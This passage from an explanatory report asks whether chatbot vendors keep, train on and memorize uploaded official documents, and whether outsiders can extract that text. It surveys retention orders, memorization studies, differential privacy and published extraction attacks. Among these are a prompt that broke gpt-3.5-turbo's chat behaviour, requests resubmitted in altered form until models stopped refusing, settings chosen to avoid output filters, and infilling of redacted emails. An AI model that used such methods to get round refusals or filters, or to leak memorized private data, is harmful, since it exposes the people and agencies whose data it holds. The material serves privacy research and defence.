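Users also publish chats, sometimes by accident. ChatGPT and Grok both let people create a link to a conversation. In the summer of 2025 journalists found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, and OpenAI withdrew the option that had made them searchable. Forbes then reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Once a shared chat is an ordinary web page, another AI company's crawler can collect it as training data, even if the user had opted out of training with the original vendor.

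A vendor's financial trouble creates another risk, because stored conversations may be among the assets a buyer wants. Crowell & Moring report that in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, the judge had to appoint a privacy ombudsman because the privacy policy was ambiguous.

Courts can also stop a vendor from deleting chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected, but it confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, VentureBeat reported. Many users learned of this only in June, and until then had reason to believe that OpenAI still erased deleted chats within about 30 days.

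The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI said the order changed nothing about training, so a user's opt-out still applied to a chat that the company could no longer delete. It also said it would store the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it.

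OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but the company did not immediately erase the data it had already set aside. The CISA uploads happened while the duty was in force, so if the acting director used one of the covered plans, deleting the chats at the time would not have removed OpenAI's copies.

Stored chats can also reach people outside the vendor. In the same lawsuit, the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Any single chat was unlikely to be in the sample, and a protective order limited who could read it. But de-identification, like the filters vendors use before training, could easily miss a paragraph of official prose.

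## When does a model memorize a text it has seen only once or a few times?

If a vendor trains on the contracting officer's memo, the model probably won't learn to reproduce it from a single copy. In one large controlled experiment, models began to reproduce ordinary passages word for word at about sixteen copies, while one copy made a text only slightly easier to predict. But those models were small by commercial standards, and larger models need fewer copies. Training can also go over a text several times even if the dataset contains it only once.

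### Why training stores particular texts

General knowledge of grammar and subject matter helps a model predict most tokens, but it doesn't help with the digits of a random account number. Training can lower the loss on those digits only by adjusting the weights to make them more likely after the words that precede them, and each pass over the memo adjusts the weights slightly in that direction.

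*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason why training cannot skip such details. Natural data has a long tail of rare cases that together make up a large share of the data, so a learner that ignores everything it sees only once loses a lot of accuracy. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), the useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from the useless ones. A learner that aims for near-optimal accuracy then has to memorize both useful examples, such as an obscure fact, and useless ones, such as an account number. The theory deals with labels in classification tasks, so it explains why some memorization is likely but not how much to expect from a chatbot.

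A model's capacity limits how much text it can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much of the strings each model stored. Storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights holds about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, those bits would leave roughly five for the whole 2,500-token memo, while the account number alone takes 30 bits to store.

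Models don't spread their capacity evenly, though, and the same calculation is less reassuring for a large model. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights and ten trillion training tokens would have about 900 bits of capacity per memo. General knowledge would take up most of that, but the model could still have room to store a 30-bit number.

### How to measure memorization

A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the open model OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It succeeded on about 7.5 percent of passages from its training data and about 1.8 percent of comparable passages it had never trained on. Roughly a quarter of its correct completions of training passages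 were therefore due to prediction rather than memorization.

*Counterfactual memorization* builds this comparison into the definition. It is the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it would have predicted the text without that training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

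Here $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on dataset $S$, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. One average is over many datasets that include $x$, and the other is over many that don't. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and not the other 300. An old news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. A templated article about stock options scored 0.04, since a model could learn nearly all of it from its many near-copies.

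Training a commercial model 400 times to study one memo is impractical. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only one training run. It measures how much more predictable a batch of text becomes after the model trains on it, then subtracts the change over the same period in text the model never trained on. The result is an average for the batch, so it can't show how much the model memorized any single document.

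For a short secret such as the account number, a more convenient measure is *exposure*, from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted canaries, made-up strings with a random part, in training data. They then ranked the planted string against all the others they could have planted, from most to least probable according to the trained model:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true string})$$

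There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the memo's true number ranks first among them, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits, and someone who can score candidates with the model needs only a thousand guesses to find it. If it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1 bit, and the model's ranking doesn't help someone guess it.

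Even maximum exposure doesn't mean that a chatbot will output the number. In one of these tests, the canary 281265017 ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a program that always picks the most likely next token would have gotten the first digit wrong.

### What changes the rate

The early canary tests showed that memorization depends heavily on the amount of other training text. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence with a made-up Social Security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model could complete the number from its first few digits. But training went over that small dataset repeatedly, so the model processed the sentence far more than once. The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's e-mail completion tool, which was trained on billions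 of word sequences. Canaries that made up about one in a billion of those sequences showed no sign of memorization, and even 10,000 insertions produced an exposure of only 10, enough to put a canary in the top thousandth of candidates.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how duplication, model size and prompt length affect memorization in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. Each model was given the beginning of a training text and succeeded if it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33 percent of the test texts from a 50-token prompt and 65 percent from a 450-token one. The sample deliberately favored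 heavily duplicated text, so the rates for ordinary documents would be far lower. The effect of prompt length works in the agency's favor, because a stranger would not have 450 tokens of the memo to start from, though a former colleague might.

Text that is copied many times in a corpus is often simple, so studying it cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from that of content. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inserting passages at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted each test text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table covers their largest model and longest training run. Each score is the probability that the best of four statistical tests ranks a random inserted text above a random text that the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

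| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy left a faint trace, and 64 copies left an unmistakable one. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but verbatim reproduction didn't increase until sixteen copies. At sixteen copies, someone who already had most of a planted biography could use that model to fill in the missing details with nearly 100 percent accuracy, while someone with only the person's name did much worse.

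Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so the effect depends on a text's share of the training data. When they planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. It memorized texts planted only in the last quarter more strongly than texts spread over the whole run. Vendors don't publish the order of their training data, but OpenAI gathered some of GPT-6 Astra's less than a month before release, so recent chats could well come late in training.

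Models memorize some kinds of unusual text more than ordinary text, and other kinds less. Zhang and colleagues found the highest counterfactual memorization in unusual text such as tables, capital letters and mixed languages. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that models usually memorized shorter stretches of a text when its words were shuffled. The results probably differ because training most improves a model's predictions of text that it couldn't have predicted beforehand but can still learn. In Zhang and colleagues' study, counterfactual memorization was lower for the hardest documents, which even the models trained on them predicted badly. News reports of specific events scored fairly high, and the memo's distinctive paragraph probably resembles those. The New South Wales spreadsheet, a table with about six rows per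 person, combines an unusual format with likely repetition.

Vendors' training methods also affect memorization, and outsiders can't see most of them. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a setting that shifts training toward memorization. Turning it up lowered the loss on the endings of texts that occurred exactly once from 3.42 to 2.94, a smaller effect than for repeated texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that fill in masked words in several passes leak much less memorized personal information than models that write from left to right.

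Google's own measurements suggest that its methods have improved. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google's open model could reproduce less than 0.1 percent of sampled training texts, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports even lower rates. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a continued decline for Google's large commercial models. Google's detection software found no personal information in the memorized outputs of Gemma 3 or Gemini 2.5. However, Gemma 3 produced near-copies about 24 times as often as exact copies.

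### Can a single copy be enough?

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model memorizes a text it has seen once, using Pythia, a family of open research models. They took partly trained models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, put a new 256-token text into one batch of training data, and continued training for 200 steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the text appeared. At that peak, the larger model, trained with batches of 128 texts, could continue the text for only about 12 tokens. Recall was weaker with larger batches, such as the 1,024 texts used in Pythia's original training.

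Huang and colleagues also examined texts that a Pythia model seemed to have memorized from very few appearances. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and about a fifth were variants of more common texts that an exact search had missed. The rest followed predictable patterns, such as numbered sequences. They concluded that a model probably doesn't memorize a long text it has seen only once. Their conclusion is persuasive for the memo's paragraph but less so for its account number, which can be as short as three tokens.

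Morris and colleagues reached a similar result by removing every duplicate from a collection of web text and training models on larger and larger portions of it. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), developers of a multilingual model prompted it with half of each of 965 documents from the final part of its training data. The model rarely continued them verbatim, and one of the exceptions, an Estonian medical text, appeared in the training data several times.

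Some evidence suggests that models can memorize text they have seen only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines Comma, an open model. Without any particular prompt, Comma produced 1,767 outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. In 18 percent of them, the first 50 tokens of the copied stretch occurred exactly once in the training index. Some of these are presumably the disguised variants that Huang and colleagues describe. The model may also have trained on some of these texts more than once, because developers often repeat their better sources during training.

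Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation of how a model could retain a rare text. They simulated training steps at saved stages of several Pythia models and calculated whether other data pushed the weights toward a memorized text or away from it. For texts that occurred more than five times, other data kept weakening the memorization, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. For memorized texts that occurred five times or fewer, other data had almost no effect on average. But these were texts the finished models could recite, so the experiment cannot show how often models memorize rare texts.

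The planted-text experiments are the strongest evidence because they control how many copies of a text the model is trained on. They suggest that a model trained on one copy retains faint traces of the text but does not recite long passages. Their main weakness is that none used a model with more than 8 billion weights. Morris and colleagues' reassuring prediction that simple membership tests will fail may also not apply to much larger models. It assumes at least 100 training tokens per weight, and a trillion-weight model trained on ten trillion tokens would have only ten.

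### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

These experiments concern pretraining or a continuation of it. Fine-tuning could make memorization more likely, because the dataset is much smaller, the model may train on it several times, and little later training follows that could overwrite what it memorized. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on reports of drug side effects in three passes, using a common shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Adding more weights increased memorization, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The texts that the fine-tuned model predicted best were also the ones it tended to reproduce. These results are useful evidence of how fine-tuning technique affects memorization, but they give no rate for a single chat among millions.

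Whether the memo's details appear in the prompt or in the chatbot's answer may matter more than the number of passes. If the loss covers only the answers, the model is trained to predict the text of the answers but not the memo in the prompt. An officer who asks for a general summary then exposes the gist, while one who asks for the payment details in a table exposes the account number, because the answer repeats it. If the vendor splits a long chat into ten examples, the memo would appear ten times, but only as context that the model isn't trained to predict.

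Reinforcement learning probably carries a lower risk than fine-tuning, but measurements are much scarcer, so this assessment rests on how the method works. It rewards the model's own answers, not reproduction of the prompt. A simple good-or-bad score carries at most one bit of information, and the account number contains 30. Rewarding an answer that quotes the number could make those digits slightly more likely, but the model would far more easily learn the general skill of copying figures accurately from a document. The risk rises if the vendor also fine-tunes the model on the rewarded answers.

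### One upload, twenty uploads and boilerplate

If a memo is uploaded once and used once in pretraining, the model looks very unlikely to reproduce its distinctive paragraph verbatim. The account number's exposure may rise by a few bits, but nothing in these experiments suggests that one pass over trillions of tokens would bring it near 30 bits.

If twenty colleagues upload the same memo, that would be enough copies for substantial memorization in the Hubble experiment, but a commercial corpus is much larger. Twenty copies in ten trillion tokens are the same share as one copy in 500 billion tokens, which the 8-billion-weight model memorized only slightly. A commercial model may be many times larger and memorize more from the same share, so this comparison probably understates the risk. If the vendor instead used all twenty chats in fine-tuning, other data would dilute them much less.

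Twenty chats could also contain twenty different summaries of the memo. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and those models could still supply the personal details. The 8-billion-weight model trained on many paraphrases was better at answering from a name alone than the same-sized model trained on identical copies. Varied summaries may therefore teach a model what the memo says even if it never learns the wording, and a check for verbatim copying would miss that.

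By contrast, a model can probably complete the memo's boilerplate whether or not anyone uploaded the memo. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers picked 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-weight model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new version, which could still complete a significant share of them. Software licenses, which exist in many near-identical versions, were a typical kind of memorized text. If an agency finds its standard clauses in a chatbot's answer, that is therefore weak evidence that the memo was in the training data. Boilerplate may even protect the account number somewhat, because if thousands of memos use the same words before different numbers, those words don't help the model predict this particular number.

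### What limits memorization

Removing duplicates is the simplest protection, since repetition has a strong effect on memorization. It would reduce twenty identical files to one, but for twenty chats with different questions and answers, the software has to look for shared passages and may still miss edited versions. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorized some texts with only a few copies, and warned that removing duplicates won't prevent every leak.

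*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomized training procedure $A$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. The training software limits how much each record can change the weights in one step and adds random noise to the batch's combined change. In their canary tests, Carlini and colleagues found that this method eliminated memorization completely but reduced the model's quality somewhat. Ordinary remedies, such as stopping training early, did not eliminate memorization.

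*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-weight model that Google pretrained entirely with the method. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the memo's account number appears in only one such sequence, someone who had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it would have at most about a 7.5-in-a-billion chance after consulting the model.

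The guarantee weakens quickly when information is spread over several records. The 2,500-token memo fills at least three sequences, so for the memo as a whole, ε can reach 6 and the multiplier about 400. Google counts repeated sequences as separate records, and its sampling could include a document up to seven times. With twenty copies of the account number, ε would be 40, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

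To measure memorization, Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. None of the outputs matched exactly or came within 10 percent of a match. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed detectable memorization, including Gemma 2, which has the same training data and older recipe as VaultGemma.

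VaultGemma performed much worse than the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. It answered 11 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 40 percent for Gemma 3. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, it scored 39 percent against 61. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The large gap on TriviaQA fits Feldman's argument, since a method that stops a model from storing rare secrets will also make it harder to store rare facts.

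A vendor that uses chats only in fine-tuning could apply differential privacy to that stage alone, probably with smaller drawbacks. Google warns that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, but the memo would not be in that data. The vendor could also protect whole conversations, or everything from one user, instead of 1,024-token pieces. Even per-user protection would be weaker if twenty colleagues uploaded the same memo, because each would count as a separate user.

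## Can outsiders get memorized text out of a deployed model?

Outsiders have extracted long passages of memorized text from commercial models, including nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. But many copies of that novel exist, and the researchers already had the text they were looking for. Nobody appears to have published a similar result for a private document pasted into a chatbot. Even if a model has memorized part of the contracting officer's memo, an outsider still has to find a prompt that produces it and then recognize the output as genuine.

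### The prefix test

Researchers usually test extraction with 100 consecutive tokens of known training text. They give the model the first 50, the *prefix*, and check whether its next 50 tokens match the original. In the standard version, the program always picks the most likely next token, so each text gets one try, and only an exact match counts. Looser versions accept near-copies, for example with up to five tokens changed, added or missing.

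In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared new news articles with older training data and found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. To be safe, they doubled that length to 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, so an exact match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The memo's account number is only a few tokens long, but its digits are random, so a match there would be convincing too.

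The test assumes an unusually well-informed attacker. An outsider trying to extract the memo's distinctive paragraph this way would need the exact 37 or so words that precede it. A competitor who has only heard about the contract would not have them. The tester also has the original paragraph and can tell immediately when the model reproduces it.

An attacker can extract memorized text without the prefix, but then has little control over what comes out and can only hope that it includes a particular memo. Nasr and colleagues gave nine open models random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens with each. Depending on the model, between 0.2 and 1.4 percent of the output belonged to 50-token stretches copied from training data. The weakest model produced hundreds of thousands of different stretches, and the strongest produced nearly three million.

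### Repeated attempts and near-copies

An attacker whose first attempt fails can send the same prompt again and may get a different answer. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated how many attempts an attacker would need. If one attempt produces the target text with probability $q$, then $n$ independent attempts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. To succeed at least once with probability $p$, the attacker needs

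$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The value of $q$ is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the target. If their geometric mean is 0.87 over 50 tokens, $q$ is $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.001. A 90 percent chance of success then takes ln(0.1)/ln(0.999), or about 2,300 attempts. The number of attempts is very sensitive to the mean. At 0.95 the attacker needs 29, and at 0.7 about 130 million.

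The standard one-try test can miss text that is easy to extract. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of the target right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so its output diverged from the target. When the model instead sampled each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole target. An attacker would need about six attempts on average.

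Hayes and colleagues ran their main tests on 10,000 internal emails from the energy company Enron. These emails were in the models' training data and are probably the closest published stand-in for official memos. Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3 percent of them in the one-try test, and up to 9 percent with unlimited attempts. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.1 and 16.1 percent. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain of success in fewer than ten attempts can extract almost none of the emails from Pythia 2.8B.

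The rates would probably be lower for a memo uploaded once than for office emails, which quote one another and often exist in several copies. As a check, Hayes and colleagues also tested emails the model had never trained on, and it almost never reproduced them. These emails came from a spam collection, however, and spam may be less predictable than business correspondence.

Repeated attempts can also help an attacker recognize a secret. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of producing the memo's account number when given the words that precede it. In 22 attempts, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of seeing the number at least once, among many invented ones. Invented nine-digit numbers would rarely repeat, apart from obvious ones such as 123456789, so a number that came up twice would stand out. Attackers can often check phone or credit card numbers by other means, as Hayes and colleagues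 note, but a paragraph of official prose is much harder to check.

An exact match is also a stricter standard than most attackers need. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds the probabilities of near-copies to that of the exact text. There are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token text, too many to check, so the method builds continuations token by token and keeps only the 20 most likely at each step. The combined probability of the final continuations within five token edits of the original is a minimum estimate of the risk.

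In a standard test for memorized text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.61 percent of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Counting near-copies and any passage the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing per attempt raised the rate to 2.57 percent. The rate stayed close to zero for passages written after the model's training.

Near-copies mattered even more for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages passed only because near-copies counted, and for 1,289 of these the exact text had no chance of appearing. A typical difference was a space next to a dash, which would not matter for the memo's paragraph. However, the method requires the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots typically can't see, so they would have to send the prompt many times instead.

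### What researchers have extracted from commercial models

The prefix test works poorly on commercial chatbots because their vendors have trained them to answer users rather than continue a piece of text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, and found that with ordinary prompts only 0.02 percent of its output was copied from known web text. They then found an unusual prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot, and for $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different training passages. About 17 percent of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal information.

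They then ran the prefix test on the 1,000 longest passages. The chat model completed only 3.5 percent of them, although it had produced all of them before. A related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation completed 75 percent. A chatbot that can't finish a text may therefore still have memorized it.

The attack no longer works, and it worked only on that model. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published. They counted an output as confirmed training data only if they found it in nine terabytes of public web text or, for a small sample, through Google. They would therefore have missed a private government memo even if the model had reproduced it.

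*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The share counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

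| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers used only the paid interfaces that software developers use. These let them adjust settings such as the length of each answer, which helped them avoid the vendors' output filters. They chose the settings that worked best for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four.

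Most of their other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models were trained, and failed at the first step with all four models. The vendors have since released newer models, and these results don't show how easy it is to extract memorized text from those.

### Copying and ordinary predictability

A match with training text does not always prove memorization, because the prompt may have supplied the words or the text may be easy to predict. The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study from March 2026, shows how much this can matter. The study used a service some vendors sell that lets customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's trained habits and bring out memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that "coverage" of the novel *Gone Girl* was about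 6 percent for the baseline and 35 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. For some books, coverage reached 85 to 90 percent.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that those percentages are misleading. The coverage score counts any run of five matching words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. A capable model with 100 tries per passage could rebuild many short phrases from the names and events in the summary. The researchers who reported the percentages did not run the procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how often this happens. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, it still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result they described as "near-zero extraction".

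Cooper also estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000, a figure the original study did not report. The criticism of the coverage percentages is convincing. But Cooper accepts the long verbatim passages, the longest about 460 words, as real extraction. Fine-tuning access therefore gives an outsider another way to get memorized text.

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues proposed a general remedy in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, the paper with the short Wikipedia completions. Researchers choose control texts that resemble the suspected training text in source, format and length but that the model can't have trained on. They run the same test on both and give each text a score, usually the probability that the model produces it. For a suspected text $s$ and $N$ controls, they compute

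$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

A small value means that few unseen texts score as high as the suspected text. With 5,000 unseen texts as controls and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the suspected text has to score higher than the 50th-best control. If the prompt gives the answer away, the controls score just as high and the suspected text doesn't pass.

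Cooper and colleagues show why this is necessary using an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation and treats success as a sign of memorization. The method worked on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model they used, Llama 2 13B, was trained.

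Longer matches avoid most of the false alarms that Cooper and colleagues found with ten-token continuations. When the continuation was 50 tokens long, OLMo completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and only 0.04 percent of the unseen ones. But the comparison can't show that a text is absent from the weights, since a different prompt might still extract it.

The same method shows how much memorized text an attacker could not practically extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, with a newer novel by its author as the control. The model had memorized 68.5 percent of the book by this standard, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3 percent word for word. If the model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage on each attempt, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of extracting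 it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

### Why a memo is harder to extract than a famous novel

Popular novels are widely copied and quoted online, and repetition greatly increases memorization. Even among published books, the amount memorized varies widely. Cooper and colleagues found essentially no memorization of the novel *Killer Instinct* in Llama 3.1 70B, although it was in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from a book collection that AI developers have often used for training, from four commercial models and failed at the first step with all of them. A memo that one officer pasted into a chatbot has had far less exposure than either book.

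A novel is also easier to prompt for than a memo. Anyone can look up its first sentence, and once the model has started correctly, its own output supplies the context for the next page. A memo often opens with boilerplate shared by thousands of others, so the model could continue with any of them. The attacker would have no original to check the result against and might not know the memo exists.

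In other respects the memo is an easier target. An attacker may need only the account number or one paragraph, not 96 percent of the text. Refusals and filters designed to protect published books may also do little to protect a memo. Gemini's interface sometimes withheld text with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but such a filter probably wouldn't recognize an unpublished document.

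### Redacted copies and private prompts

A redacted copy could give an outsider most of what the prefix test requires. Agencies often release documents with sensitive details blacked out, for example in response to public records requests. If an agency released the memo with only the account number removed, anyone would have the exact words before and after it.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, simulated this with Enron emails. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. They fine-tuned two, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 emails in five passes and then hid the email addresses and phone numbers. LLaDA correctly filled in 40.5 percent of the addresses and 28.9 percent of the phone numbers, compared with 1.4 and 0.3 percent before fine-tuning, so very little of this was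 guesswork.

Ordinary models, which generate text from left to right, have the same weakness. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9 percent of the addresses when given the text before them. The rate rose to about 50 percent when Wang and Asokan generated 16 candidates for each address and kept the one that best fit the text after it.

Wang and Asokan then trained LLaDA further on general instructions, as a vendor might before release. Afterward, it recovered fewer e-mail addresses but about as many phone numbers. They suspect that later training partly overwrites addresses because they resemble ordinary language, while random digits survive because they bear little resemblance to it. If so, the memo's account number might also survive later training. But five passes over a small set of emails leave a much stronger trace than pretraining on the memo would.

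Wang and Asokan also tried to recover private prompts from known responses. Someone who had the chatbot's summary of the memo, for instance, might want to reconstruct the memo. They fine-tuned the two diffusion models on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, then gave them the responses and asked for the prompts. LLaDA reproduced 3.36 percent of the prompts exactly, and Dream reproduced 1.78 percent.

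This result is hard to apply to the memo. The test prompts had at most 100 tokens, while the memo has about 2,500, and the training covered the prompts as well as the responses. Wang and Asokan also say that left-to-right models can't be attacked this way. An attacker could still use such a model to score how well a guessed prompt fits a response, but would have to come up with the guess.

Outsiders can sometimes get prompts out of a left-to-right model without knowing the responses. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 13B only the formatting markers that open a user's turn. The model then wrote a user's question, which often closely resembled an example from its fine-tuning data. This method requires control over the markers, which vendors of closed models don't normally give users.

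### Facts without the original wording

Barbero and colleagues found almost no matches when they compared the wording of OLMo's outputs with its training examples. When they compared meaning instead, they found at least ten times as many. In one case, the model repeated a math problem from its training data but changed most of the multiple-choice answers. Some of the similarity may simply reflect the predictable patterns of exam questions. Still, a model could reveal a memo's substance this way without reproducing its account number.

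A fact can be easier to extract than any sentence that states it, because there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose the memo describes an agency's plan to drop a supplier, and a model could produce 1,000 wordings of that fact, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Together, those wordings would appear in one answer out of ten. A search for the memo's exact sentences would miss nearly all of these answers. Wei and colleagues' experiments with paraphrased biographies suggest that training on varied summaries can make such leaks more likely.

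The books study contains a similar case. GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, but it wrote a scene with the right characters and much the same events. This may be a bigger problem for an agency than for a novelist, because the events themselves may be the secret. However, the model could have learned the plot from summaries, reviews and fan sites, whereas the memo's distinctive paragraph has no such secondary sources.

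The attacker may not need the original context either. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes an attack on booking assistants that convert each conversation into a short list of facts, such as the price and area of a restaurant. The attacker tries to extract these lists without having any of the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) covers tests that use plain questions, some of which don't name anyone, to try to elicit Enron employees' e-mail addresses. Further training on harmless facts made such leaks worse. Vendors want models to recall facts better, so they could increase this risk unintentionally.

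Proving that a paraphrased fact came from the memo is harder. A model might correctly guess from news reports of late deliveries that an agency will drop a supplier, or it might make up a plausible answer. Asking matched questions about similar contracts that nobody had submitted would help distinguish recall from guessing or invention. If the model's answers about those contracts were just as specific and just as often right, its answer about the supplier probably didn't depend on the memo.

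## Can an agency find out whether its document was used?

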